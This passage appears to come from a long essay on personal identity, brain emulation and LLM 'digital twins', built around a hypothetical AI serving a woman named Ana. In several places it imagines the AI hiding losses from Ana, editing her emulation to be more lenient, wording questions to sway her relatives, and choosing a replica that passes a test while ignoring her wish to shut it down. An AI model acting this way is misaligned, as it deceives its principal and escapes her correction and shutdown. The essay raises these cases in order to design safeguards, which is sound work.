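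There doesn't seem to be a later edition of the survey. Philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020 mostly kept their opinions, so the results may still be roughly right, although many respondents have probably talked to far more capable AI systems since then.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite opinion among people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 practitioners invited between April and June 2025, 22 answered. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that an optimal emulation of them would be a real revival with continuous experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against it, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be.

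| Respondents and question | Survival or revival | Death or no revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Philosophers, mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Biostasis practitioners, emulation | 73% | 23% | 5% |

The practitioners were not a representative sample. McKenzie and colleagues found them among their co-authors' contacts and the speakers at a biostasis conference, and people who think emulation is death have less reason to join a field that treats it as one of its main hopes. Even if the 22 had been chosen at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 73 per cent would run from about 52 to 87 per cent. Practitioners who didn't want biostasis for themselves also answered on behalf of someone they knew who had signed up, so some of the answers may be guesses about another person's opinion. McKenzie and colleagues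 mention an earlier survey of cryonicists in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic about having survived, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was. So if Ana's AI asked her emulation whether it was Ana, the answer would mainly reflect what Ana had thought about uploading before the scan.

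*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large survey, analysed answers from 2,657 neuroscientists. About 35 per cent agreed that a human being is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out, which is close to what an uploader has to believe. About 22 per cent agreed that neuroscience will achieve mental uploading, but that is a forecast about technology. Only 1.39 per cent of the people who received the invitation responded.

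The neuroscientists' answers were also not always consistent. About 64 per cent agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, and 43 per cent agreed that it is not entirely reducible to the functioning of the nervous system. Because those figures total 107 per cent, roughly 6 per cent or more must have agreed, at least partly, with both. Since some neuroscientists gave conflicting answers about their own subject, a one-line answer about uploading is weak evidence of a settled view.

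### Whether the public accepts one person in two places

Philosophers usually assume that a person can't be in two places at once, which is why two copies of Ana pose such a problem. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether other people assume this too. They paid Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read stories about a man called Derek.

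In the first experiment, Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth. All participants read that a figure then steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. Half of them also read that a second figure steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of those who read about two figures, 70 per cent said that Derek had hugged both women, and 56 per cent ticked both planets when asked where he was, compared with 2 per cent of the other group. This last difference is large, with a Cramér's V of 0.60 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

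| Experiment | Participants | What differed between the versions | Put Derek in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One traveller arrives, or two | 2% with one, 56% with two |
| 2 | 101 | Surgeons transplant half of his brain, or each half into a new body | 6% with one, 51% with two |
| 3 | 101 | The travellers fetch clothes, or children | 81% overall |
| 4 | 154 | They stay for a second, an hour or a week | 77% overall |
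| 5 | 100 | Both gain weight, or one gains and one loses | 88% overall |
| 6 | 100 | One traveller or two, in a shorter story | 19% with one, 79% with two |

In experiments 3 to 5, the differences between versions had no clear effect. People were as willing to say that Derek was in two places for a week as for a second.

The figures rise sharply after the second experiment, but this may not mean that people found the later stories more convincing. Weaver and Turri first asked where Derek was at the end. From the third experiment on, they asked, yes or no, whether he was in each place at any point. The later stories were also about errands. In the fourth experiment, the travellers step back into the teletransporter once they have the clothes, and readers may have expected them to become one man again. Parfit said that he would remain one person if he divided his mind in an exam, partly because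 it would soon reunite.

These stories also make the idea easier to accept than Ana's case does. In the first, nobody remains on Earth, so it resembles two emulations made from one destructive scan more than a harmless scan that leaves the original woman alive. The travellers who fetch Derek's clothes have a single errand, whereas biological Ana and her emulation want opposite things done with the same shares. Many people might call both of them Ana, but that wouldn't settle whose order the AI should follow.

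### Which traits people follow

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, based an experiment about money on Nozick's closest continuer theory. They asked 704 Americans to imagine that an accident in hyperspace was about to split them into two people. The participant's body, personality, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions would each go to one of the two. Whatever either person didn't get from the participant would come from a random stranger of the same age and gender. Before the split, participants divided $100,000 of compensation between the two.

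Participants gave more to whoever would have their memory and to whoever would have their personality. Both effects were moderate (partial eta squared of 0.06), each accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other traits. The body, friends and possessions had no clear effect. The most common choice was an even split, and some participants said they were being fair or making up for what one person had lost.

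Woike and colleagues then asked 821 other people to name one of the two as sole heir to an indivisible estate. Getting the participant's memory multiplied a person's odds of being chosen by 9.5. Personality multiplied them by 3.7, the body by 1.6 and friends by 1.5, while possessions made no clear difference. Under their fitted model, about 47 per cent of participants would choose someone who had only their memory over someone who had everything else, compared with about 13 per cent for someone who had only their body.

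This looks like strong support for the psychological view, but it doesn't show that people would prefer an emulation to the living Ana. In the experiment, a body without the participant's memory or personality has a stranger's instead. After a harmless scan, biological Ana still has her own memory, personality and body, so even a small preference for the body might lead people to choose her over the emulation.

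Strohminger and Nichols had found earlier that people thought losing moral traits changed a person more than losing other traits did. In the second study by Woike and colleagues, participants rated moral values as less important to identity than memories or personality, though more important than the body. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. If Ana became cruel after an illness, her sister might say "she isn't the same person" and still have no doubt that Ana owned her house.

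*One—but not the same* makes a similar distinction. When we ask whether an old man is the same person he was as a boy, we call him "he" at both ages and so already treat him as numerically identical. Ratings of whether someone is "the same person" may therefore measure changes in character. This explanation fits Weaver and Turri's results less well, because their participants chose sentences that used the name "Derek" for both travellers.

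Kevin Tobia found that people are more inclined to say that someone has become a different person after a change for the worse than after a change for the better. A commentator in *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* shares Tobia's worry about this asymmetry, because ordinary ideas of identity seem to underlie many moral and legal decisions.

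If an AI relied on Ana's friends to recognise her, they might accept an emulation that someone had edited to be warmer and more trusting, but not the living Ana if she had become bitter after discovering the AI's hidden losses. An AI that wanted a lenient principal would then have a reason to edit the emulation to be more pleasant.

### Approval of uploading

Other researchers have asked whether uploading is morally acceptable. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

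Participants rated their approval of his conduct from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were uncertain and 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things approved less, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). Earlier studies that Laakasuo and colleagues review found more approval among people who were anxious about death or familiar with science fiction. In those studies, religious people approved less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one.

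These results help predict who would object to uploading, but not whom they would recognise as the same person afterwards. Someone could think the scientist survived and still find what he did appalling, or think he killed himself but had every right to. The story's wording, that "he" wakes up, also presupposes that the scientist survived. Laakasuo and colleagues had the body die so that nobody would imagine two copies of the same mind, but Ana's AI would have to deal with two copies.

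### How far the wording matters

Across the two studies by Woike and colleagues, participants who had to name a sole heir identified about 0.4 of a standard deviation more strongly with one of the two people than participants who had divided money. They were also more likely to say that they had survived. The studies differed in other ways too, so the task may not fully explain these results, but being asked to pick one person plausibly makes people think of one person as themselves.

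*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* holds that if such judgments come from cognitive biases, there is at least an initial reason to be suspicious of them, an idea it traces to Williams's two descriptions of one experiment. An AI could exploit these biases without lying, by choosing how to word a question. It could ask Ana's sister "Does Ana still want to keep the shares?" when it favoured the emulation, and "Should this program be able to stop Ana's sale?" when it didn't. If people's opinions are to count, someone other than the AI should write the questions.

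### Why a majority wouldn't settle who Ana is

Opinion arguably deserves more weight than philosophers usually give it. If Nozick is right that a person's own measure of closeness helps to determine who she is, then learning what people care about helps to establish who they are. Woike and colleagues quote another writer's suggestion that the way people generally perceive personal identity may be a good enough definition of it.

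This may be reasonable for deciding how to use a word, but Williams's objection to settling his puzzle by convention applies here too. Ana's chances of waking up after a scan can't depend on whether she asks philosophers or biostasis practitioners. A large majority also can't make the two Dereks one man in the strict sense if one has gained five pounds and the other has lost five. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, because they think it's unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

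Opinion is better evidence about which rules people would accept. If an AI always treated a destructive scan as death, more than a quarter of the philosophers who answered the uploading question would presumably think it had abandoned its principal. If it always obeyed the emulation, more than half would think it was taking orders from someone else. A rule that Ana chose before the scan might be easier for both groups to accept, because neither would have to give up its view of what happened to her.

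### The missing question about authority

None of these studies covers whom an agent should obey. The closest, by Woike and colleagues, is about property, and people might answer differently about authority because an inheritance is a single gift, while a principal keeps giving orders. Participants might give money to a copy because they want it to have a good life, without wanting it to control their own lives.

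People might also regard an emulation as a stranger but think the AI should obey it because Ana had appointed it. A study that asks only "Is this Ana?" would count them as opposing the emulation's authority.

A better experiment would show people the two messages about the shares and ask separately who is Ana, who owns the shares, which order the AI should follow and who may shut it down. It could vary, between participants, whether Ana, a thief or the AI had started the emulation, and whether Ana had named a successor in writing. If naming a successor changed people's answers about whom the AI should obey but not about who is Ana, a legislator could make rules for authority without waiting for agreement about who survives a scan. If the answers always changed together, such rules would be harder to defend to the public, because people would see a ruling on who controls the AI as a ruling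 on whether Ana was dead.

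## Neuroscience evidence on how faithful a brain emulation can be

Most of these studies asked people to imagine accurate copies. A real emulation of Ana would be accurate only to some degree, and her AI would need to know how far to rely on it. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse or human brain, so the evidence comes mainly from smaller animals, especially the fruit fly.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. Faithfulness is a separate measure of how well the model's predictions match the living brain, so a model can count as an emulation without being faithful.

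The distinction comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which also gave the field an early standard of fidelity by setting out levels of success. At the lowest levels, researchers have a complete scan and an inventory of the brain's parts. The next level is a model that produces the general kinds of activity found in a brain, such as sleep and waking. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. An individual emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. The highest levels, which are partly philosophical, include being conscious and being a continuation of the original person.

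Ana's AI would need at least an individual emulation. No model of any animal has clearly reached even the species-generic level.

### The fruit fly

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to each other. To make one, researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. By 2024 they had done this for the whole brain of an adult female fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

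In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single brain-wide constant. Shiu's team set this constant using one known response, that of a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart when the fly tastes sugar. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies.

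Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right. (Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95 per cent.) This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it suggests that wiring alone determines much of what these circuits do. But Shiu's team focused on feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. Unlike many real neurons, their model neurons are silent until stimulated. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and nearly all the effects of chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond.

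In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body. In the company's video, the fly walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) reports that every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into electrical input to the model's sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons, which control turning, forward speed and the mouthpart. A separate model supplies the visual input.

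A handful of neurons therefore gives general commands, and another part of the program has to turn them into leg movements. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the 2024 brain model but not for the new connection to the body. Without that code, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring.

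In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and his colleagues connected a model of a worm's neural wiring to the simulated body of a fly. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error, to train an artificial network that translated the worm's motor signals into the fly's leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and the model revealed nothing about either animal. The journal's reviewers wanted more extensive analyses but called the evidence for the basic claim solid. Similarly, an emulation of Ana could talk and move just as she did because of whatever its makers had trained to fill the gaps in the scan.

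The release of a connectome for the male fly's whole central nervous system led to a wave of stunts in September 2026, including a fly that plays the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been over-trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

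A more careful attempt came from the Janelia research campus in the United States. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a neuroscience conference talk by Janelia researcher Mason McGill. His team linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the team cued the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one seen in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons directly made the digital fly turn.

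This comparison of activity inside the model with activity inside the animal is better evidence than a realistic walk. But the team also used machine learning to fill in what the wiring doesn't show, and a conference talk gives other researchers little to check.

### Worms, fish, mice and people

Zanichelli and colleagues review models of four other animals, and the table gives one of each.

| Animal | Size of model | What the builders measured | What they assumed or fitted | Comparison with living animals |
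|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 136 of about 300 neurons, plus a body | Wiring, and electrical properties of five neurons | Properties of the other neurons and of the synapses | Reproduced zigzag crawling towards a chemical, but no other behaviour |
| Larval zebrafish | About 3,000 neurons | Wiring of part of one fish's brain | Very simple neurons | Predicted how groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 fish |
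| Mouse | About 52,000 detailed neurons in the visual cortex | Cell types, cell densities and electrical properties | Individual connections | Predicted some features of the wiring, but a later study found errors in the pattern of electrical currents |
| Human | 86 billion simple neurons | MRI and PET scans of brain regions | Individual connections | Correlation of 0.75 with brain-scan signals across the cortex, after fitting to such signals |

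The human model has as many neurons as Ana's brain, but it isn't a copy of anyone's. Its builders knew roughly how strongly each region connects to the others and filled in the individual connections from probabilities. It also ran at least 65 times slower than a living brain.

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. When researchers released the map, they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The largest such map of a mouse brain also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain.

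One current project plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two specialised microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years therefore looks very optimistic, especially since imaging is only the first step.

### What a scan might have to capture

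An emulation of Ana would need, at minimum, a map of her own brain's wiring. A standard human connectome, if one existed, could not replace it. Even in worms, whose nervous systems are unusually alike, up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

A scan would also have to show how strong each connection is. Shiu's team estimated strength by counting synapses, but a synapse's effect also depends on its molecules, such as the receptors that detect chemical signals. Electron microscopes reveal little about these molecules. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that finer detail is visible under a light microscope, and the method can also label particular proteins. Researchers have used it to locate more than 20 kinds of protein in one piece of mouse brain, but they have never done this across a whole brain at the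 resolution needed to trace all the wiring.

Neuromodulators, which include dopamine and many small proteins, change how neurons respond without changing the wiring. For example, a hungry fly often prefers a cooler place than a well-fed one does. Researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the connectome didn't predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. An emulation with Ana's wiring but the wrong chemistry might have all her memories and yet be much calmer than she is about her AI's mistakes.

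It is less clear whether an emulation would need glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In mice recalling something frightening, glial cells called astrocytes are active in coordination with neurons. This suggests that astrocytes may matter for memory, but it doesn't show how much detail a model of them would need. An emulation would also need the rules by which Ana's synapses change when she learns. Without them, it might resemble her at first but respond to new experiences as someone else would.

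An emulation may not need every detail of a brain. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing whole branches from neurons in the visual cortex, which destroyed thousands of synapses, had little effect on which visual patterns the neurons responded to. But it is hard to tell which details an emulation can omit, because different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. Two emulations might therefore fit every recording of Ana's brain equally well and still react differently to something new.

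### Whether preserved structure contains memories

An emulation made from a preserved brain can remember Ana's life only if the preserved structure contains her memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, one group specialising in the physical basis of memory and the other drawn from neuroscience in general. Of the 312, 70.5 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, but they did not agree on which features or what scale of detail are critical.

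An earlier review, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019), similarly found that the great majority of studies supported a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive proof was still missing.

People who preserve brains are somewhat more confident. McKenzie and colleagues asked 21 biostasis practitioners what would convince them that a brain still held most of a person's long-term memories and the information critical to their identity. Seventeen accepted a traceable connectome, while four said no indirect marker would convince them. One practitioner wanted experiments showing that when a mammal's connections survive preservation, its memories do too.

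It seems right to ask for evidence that memories can be read from a preserved brain. Someone could train mice on one of two tasks, preserve and scan their brains, and see whether researchers who didn't know which task each mouse had learned could work it out from the scans. Success would show that the brain's structure contains at least one kind of memory in readable form, but reading why a person distrusts a particular bank would still be a long way off.

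### Species, individual and decision

Of the 164 predictions from Shiu's fruit fly model, 91 per cent matched experiments on living flies. The fly whose brain supplied the wiring died before anyone built the model, so the experiments used other flies. The 91 per cent therefore measures how well the model captures what flies have in common.

To test whether an emulation reproduces a particular individual, researchers need a trait that varies within the species. Even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a tendency to turn left. Researchers could record a fly's turns for several days, scan its brain, and check whether a model built from the scan matched that fly's turns more reliably than those of other flies.

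The closest thing so far to a test on an individual animal used a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual display. They trained a model on about 70 per cent of the recording and tested it on the rest, including one kind of display left out of the training data. Training the model first on data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. The model is not an emulation, because it learned from past activity without using the fish's wiring. But Zanichelli and colleagues expected a connectome of the same fish within about a year of their report. Researchers could then build a model from the fish's wiring and compare it with the fish's own activity.

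A model can predict an individual well by capturing traits that individuals share, as work on mice shows. Researchers trained one network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice, then fitted only its input and output stages to each new mouse. The fitted network predicted the new mouse's neural activity better than a network trained on that mouse alone. An emulation of Ana might similarly predict much of what she does because it is a good model of people in general.

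An emulation of Ana can also be tested on whether it makes the same decisions she would. Her sister might recognise it immediately from its jokes and childhood memories, yet it could be slightly more trusting than Ana and keep an AI running that she would have stopped. But many errors in single neurons might cancel out and leave its choices the same as hers. The 86-billion-neuron model gives some idea of how far emulation is from matching a person's decisions. After its builders trained it to predict how people would rate emotional pictures, its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings and accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation.

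### What evidence could support treating an emulation as Ana

The most convincing evidence would be that the emulation predicted what Ana did after the scan. But every current method of mapping a whole brain at the level of synapses requires a dead brain, so a harmless scan that leaves two Anas is much further off than a destructive one. After a destructive scan, Ana would have no later behaviour to compare with the emulation's predictions.

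Her family could instead hold back records of what she did before the scan. Small choices would work better than important decisions, which an accurate emulation would remember and could repeat. In her last month, Ana could make several thousand quick choices between similar pictures, meals or investments, too many to remember individually. If a harmless scan ever became possible, an examiner could give Ana and her emulation the same new problems separately on the day of the scan, before their lives had diverged much.

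Ana doesn't always give the same answers, so her emulation shouldn't have to match them perfectly. In an invented example, she answers 200 questions twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. Her emulation matches her first answers 84 per cent of the time, while a model of an average woman of her age and background matches them 76 per cent of the time. The emulation has closed 8 of the 12 percentage points between the average model and Ana herself, or two thirds of the gap. An AI that looked only at the 84 per cent would overestimate how much of Ana the emulation had captured.

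An average can also hide the errors that matter most. If five of the 200 questions were about when to shut down the AI, an emulation could get all five wrong and still score 97.5 per cent. Those decisions need a separate test, which should record the direction of each error. If the emulation disagreed with Ana in six cases and was more lenient towards the AI every time, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of unbiased errors all going that way. That would be a good reason to check whether the scan was flawed or someone had edited the emulation.

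High-stakes choices, such as selling a house or dismissing an adviser, are hard to test because people make so few of them. An emulation that chose wrongly 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 independent choices right in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With too few real choices to test, the examiner would have to use imaginary cases, and people don't always do what they said they would.

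Tuthill's sphinx also suggests that the examiner look inside the emulation. Surgeons could record some of Ana's neurons while she was alive and withhold the recordings from the people building the emulation. If the same neurons in the emulation later responded the same way, its resemblance to her would be less likely to come from training on her behaviour.

| Test | What someone could do now | What is missing |
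|---|---|---|
| Activity of the same neurons | Record up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe during brain surgery | An emulation, and recordings from more than a tiny fraction of 86 billion neurons |
| Behaviour after the scan | Nothing | A scan that leaves Ana alive, and an emulation |
| Small choices held back from before the scan | Collect Ana's choices | An emulation |
| Error compared with her own variation | Question Ana twice, and build the model of an average woman | An emulation |
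| High-stakes choices | Collect Ana's answers to imaginary cases | An emulation, and enough real cases |

Nobody can yet run any of these tests in full on a person. Ana could still start recording her half of the evidence now, because she won't be able to supply it after a destructive scan, and someone other than the AI could keep it. The first complete trial will more likely involve a fish or a fly whose behaviour researchers recorded before they mapped its brain.

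## Experiments with replicas of people built from their data

Nobody can test an emulation of a person yet, but researchers have tested thousands of replicas. The usual method is to give a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) a record of what someone has said and tell it to answer as that person would. Many researchers call the result a digital twin. Because the original person is alive, researchers can ask the person and the replica the same questions.

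### Where the figure of 85 per cent comes from

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers built replicas of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about childhood, work, family and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. Each time the researchers questioned a replica, they gave a language model the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. They compared the replica's answers with the person's on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

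The replicas chose the same answer as their originals 68.85 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for random guessing. But people don't always agree with themselves. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25 per cent of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

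A score of 1 would mean that the replica predicts people's answers as accurately as they repeat them. Adjusting for people's inconsistency is reasonable, since no model could predict answers that change for no reason, but the score is easy to mistake for the share of answers that match. A replica of Ana that scored 0.85 would agree with her on about 69 questions in 100.

Much of that agreement also comes from broad facts about the person. Replicas given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency (0.14 out of 0.29). It did not significantly reduce error in predicting choices in five economic games played for real money.

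*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the best evidence so far that a replica can match a particular person, but notes that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. It doesn't show whether a replica could convince people who know the original well.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. In 20 rounds, a friend or colleague chatted with both the real person and the replica, and picked the real one 13 times. In ten other rounds, the replica competed with a human friend who was also imitating the team member, and the judge chose the replica seven times. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. The conversations were also on set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so a replica could do well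 by sounding like the person without sharing their judgement about anything important.

### New questions for the same people

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each, so that anyone could build and test replicas of them. The first replicas were about 72 per cent accurate on questions withheld from the model, which is 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions again. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so if Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her replica answers 6, the replica scores 83 per cent on that question.

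In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes from job applications to sharing news articles. They compared the full replicas with versions of the model given less information.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
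| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have replicas that also do. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the replicas typically accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people on a question. Accuracy hardly changed with the amount of personal information, because the model could get close to most people's answers without any.

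Peng and colleagues also found that the replicas varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The replicas tended to be more trusting than their originals, more accepting of algorithms in hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising. If Ana's replica erred in the same direction, it would probably be too lenient towards her AI.

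Changing the model hasn't made much difference on the original questions. Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several models on them in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. In a scenario about whether to accept a vaccine, replicas built on five of the models refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time, while about 45 per cent of people typically refuse.

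### Replicas against the average answer

A replica should at least do better than a guess that ignores the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a rule that predicts that each participant will give the other participants' average answer. The rule scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. On the questions from *Twin-2K-500*, it scored 75.6 per cent and the replicas scored 72.7.

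The rule had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the same question, so it could not be used for a question that no one had answered before. The same caution applies to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tested predictions of people's decisions about privacy. Choosing the most common answer was right 48.8 per cent of the time and the best language model 40.4 per cent, but the researchers had worked out the most common answers partly from the participants' own answers. Even so, these comparisons show that a replica can score in the seventies without identifying much that is specific to the person it copies.

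To measure what is particular, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average answer. If the average participant rates a proposal 60 out of 100 and Ana rates it 20, her deviation is −40. Some of that would reappear if they asked her again, and some was chance. Participants had answered some of the *Twin-2K-500* questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues divide the variation in deviations into parts:

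- 38.8 per cent was noise that changed between the two occasions.
- 6.4 per cent came from people's stable tendency to give higher or lower answers in general.
- 54.8 per cent came from people's stable reactions to particular questions.

The last part is what an AI would most need to know about Ana. The replicas recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. Training two of the models further on human answers made them worse at recovering it.

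The replicas contained some information about their originals. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions in Peng's studies among the participants, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations fell from 4.44 per cent to almost nothing. A simple statistical method that could also learn from other people's answers to each question reached 9 per cent with the same records, so the records probably contain more information than the language model used.

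Two other results are more encouraging. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built replicas of 500 people from a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 withheld questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and their best correlation 0.59, about three times the average in Peng's studies. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it each person's other survey answers as well as the interview. In a check on 200 participants, these replicas agreed with their originals on 73 per cent of questions and with a version of the model that knew nothing about the person on 64 per cent. The participants agreed with themselves 80 per cent of the time. (Several members of Park's team have since founded or taken a stake in companies that simulate people, though they designed the study and collected the data before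 that.)

These replicas answered questions from the same surveys that supplied much of their information, whereas Peng's were tested on new studies. That may explain a good part of the difference. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset, where replicas recovered far more about people's support for policies than about their answers to other questions. In their revised version, Park and colleagues still found no benefit from richer records in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

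Ana's messages may therefore be a decent guide to her opinions on subjects she often wrote about, but they are likely to be less useful for predicting whether she would shut down an AI that had hidden losses from her, if nothing like that had ever happened to her.

### How a replica can score 85 per cent and miss what is unusual about Ana

Suppose Ana answers 200 yes-or-no questions. She gives the usual answer for a woman of her age and background on 170 of them and the opposite answer on the other 30. One company builds a replica that always gives the usual answer. Another builds one that gets some of the 170 wrong but most of the 30 right.

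| | 170 questions where Ana is typical | 30 questions where she is unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replica | 170 right | None right | 85% |
| Second replica | 150 right | 20 right | 85% |

The first replica has learned nothing about Ana beyond her age and background, and dividing its accuracy by her own consistency doesn't reveal this. If she repeats 85 per cent of her answers two weeks later, both replicas get a normalised score of 1.00, as though each predicted her as well as she predicts herself. But the answers she changes may be about things she hardly cares about, while the first replica gets every one of her distinctive opinions wrong.

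One of those opinions might be that she should switch off any AI that conceals even a small loss. An AI allowed to choose any replica that scored at least 85 per cent could pick the first one and truthfully report that the replica had passed.

Testing replicas of several women like Ana would expose the first company's method, because the replicas would all give identical answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) applied a related check to personality questionnaires, examining people with low and high scores on a trait separately. It found that many models' answers stayed close to the population average, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

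### Speaking for patients who cannot decide

When an adult patient loses the capacity to make medical decisions, a surrogate, often a close relative, usually takes over. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. An advance directive can help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people don't write one, and that the directives people do write often don't cover the situation that arises. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that surrogates are often wrong about what patients want and often find the responsibility very stressful.

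In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and about characteristics such as their age, religion and education. A model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would probably want.

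Critics objected that predicting a patient's preferences from those of similar people threatens her autonomy, because the decision should reflect her own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that would further train a language model on the patient's own digital records, such as social media posts.

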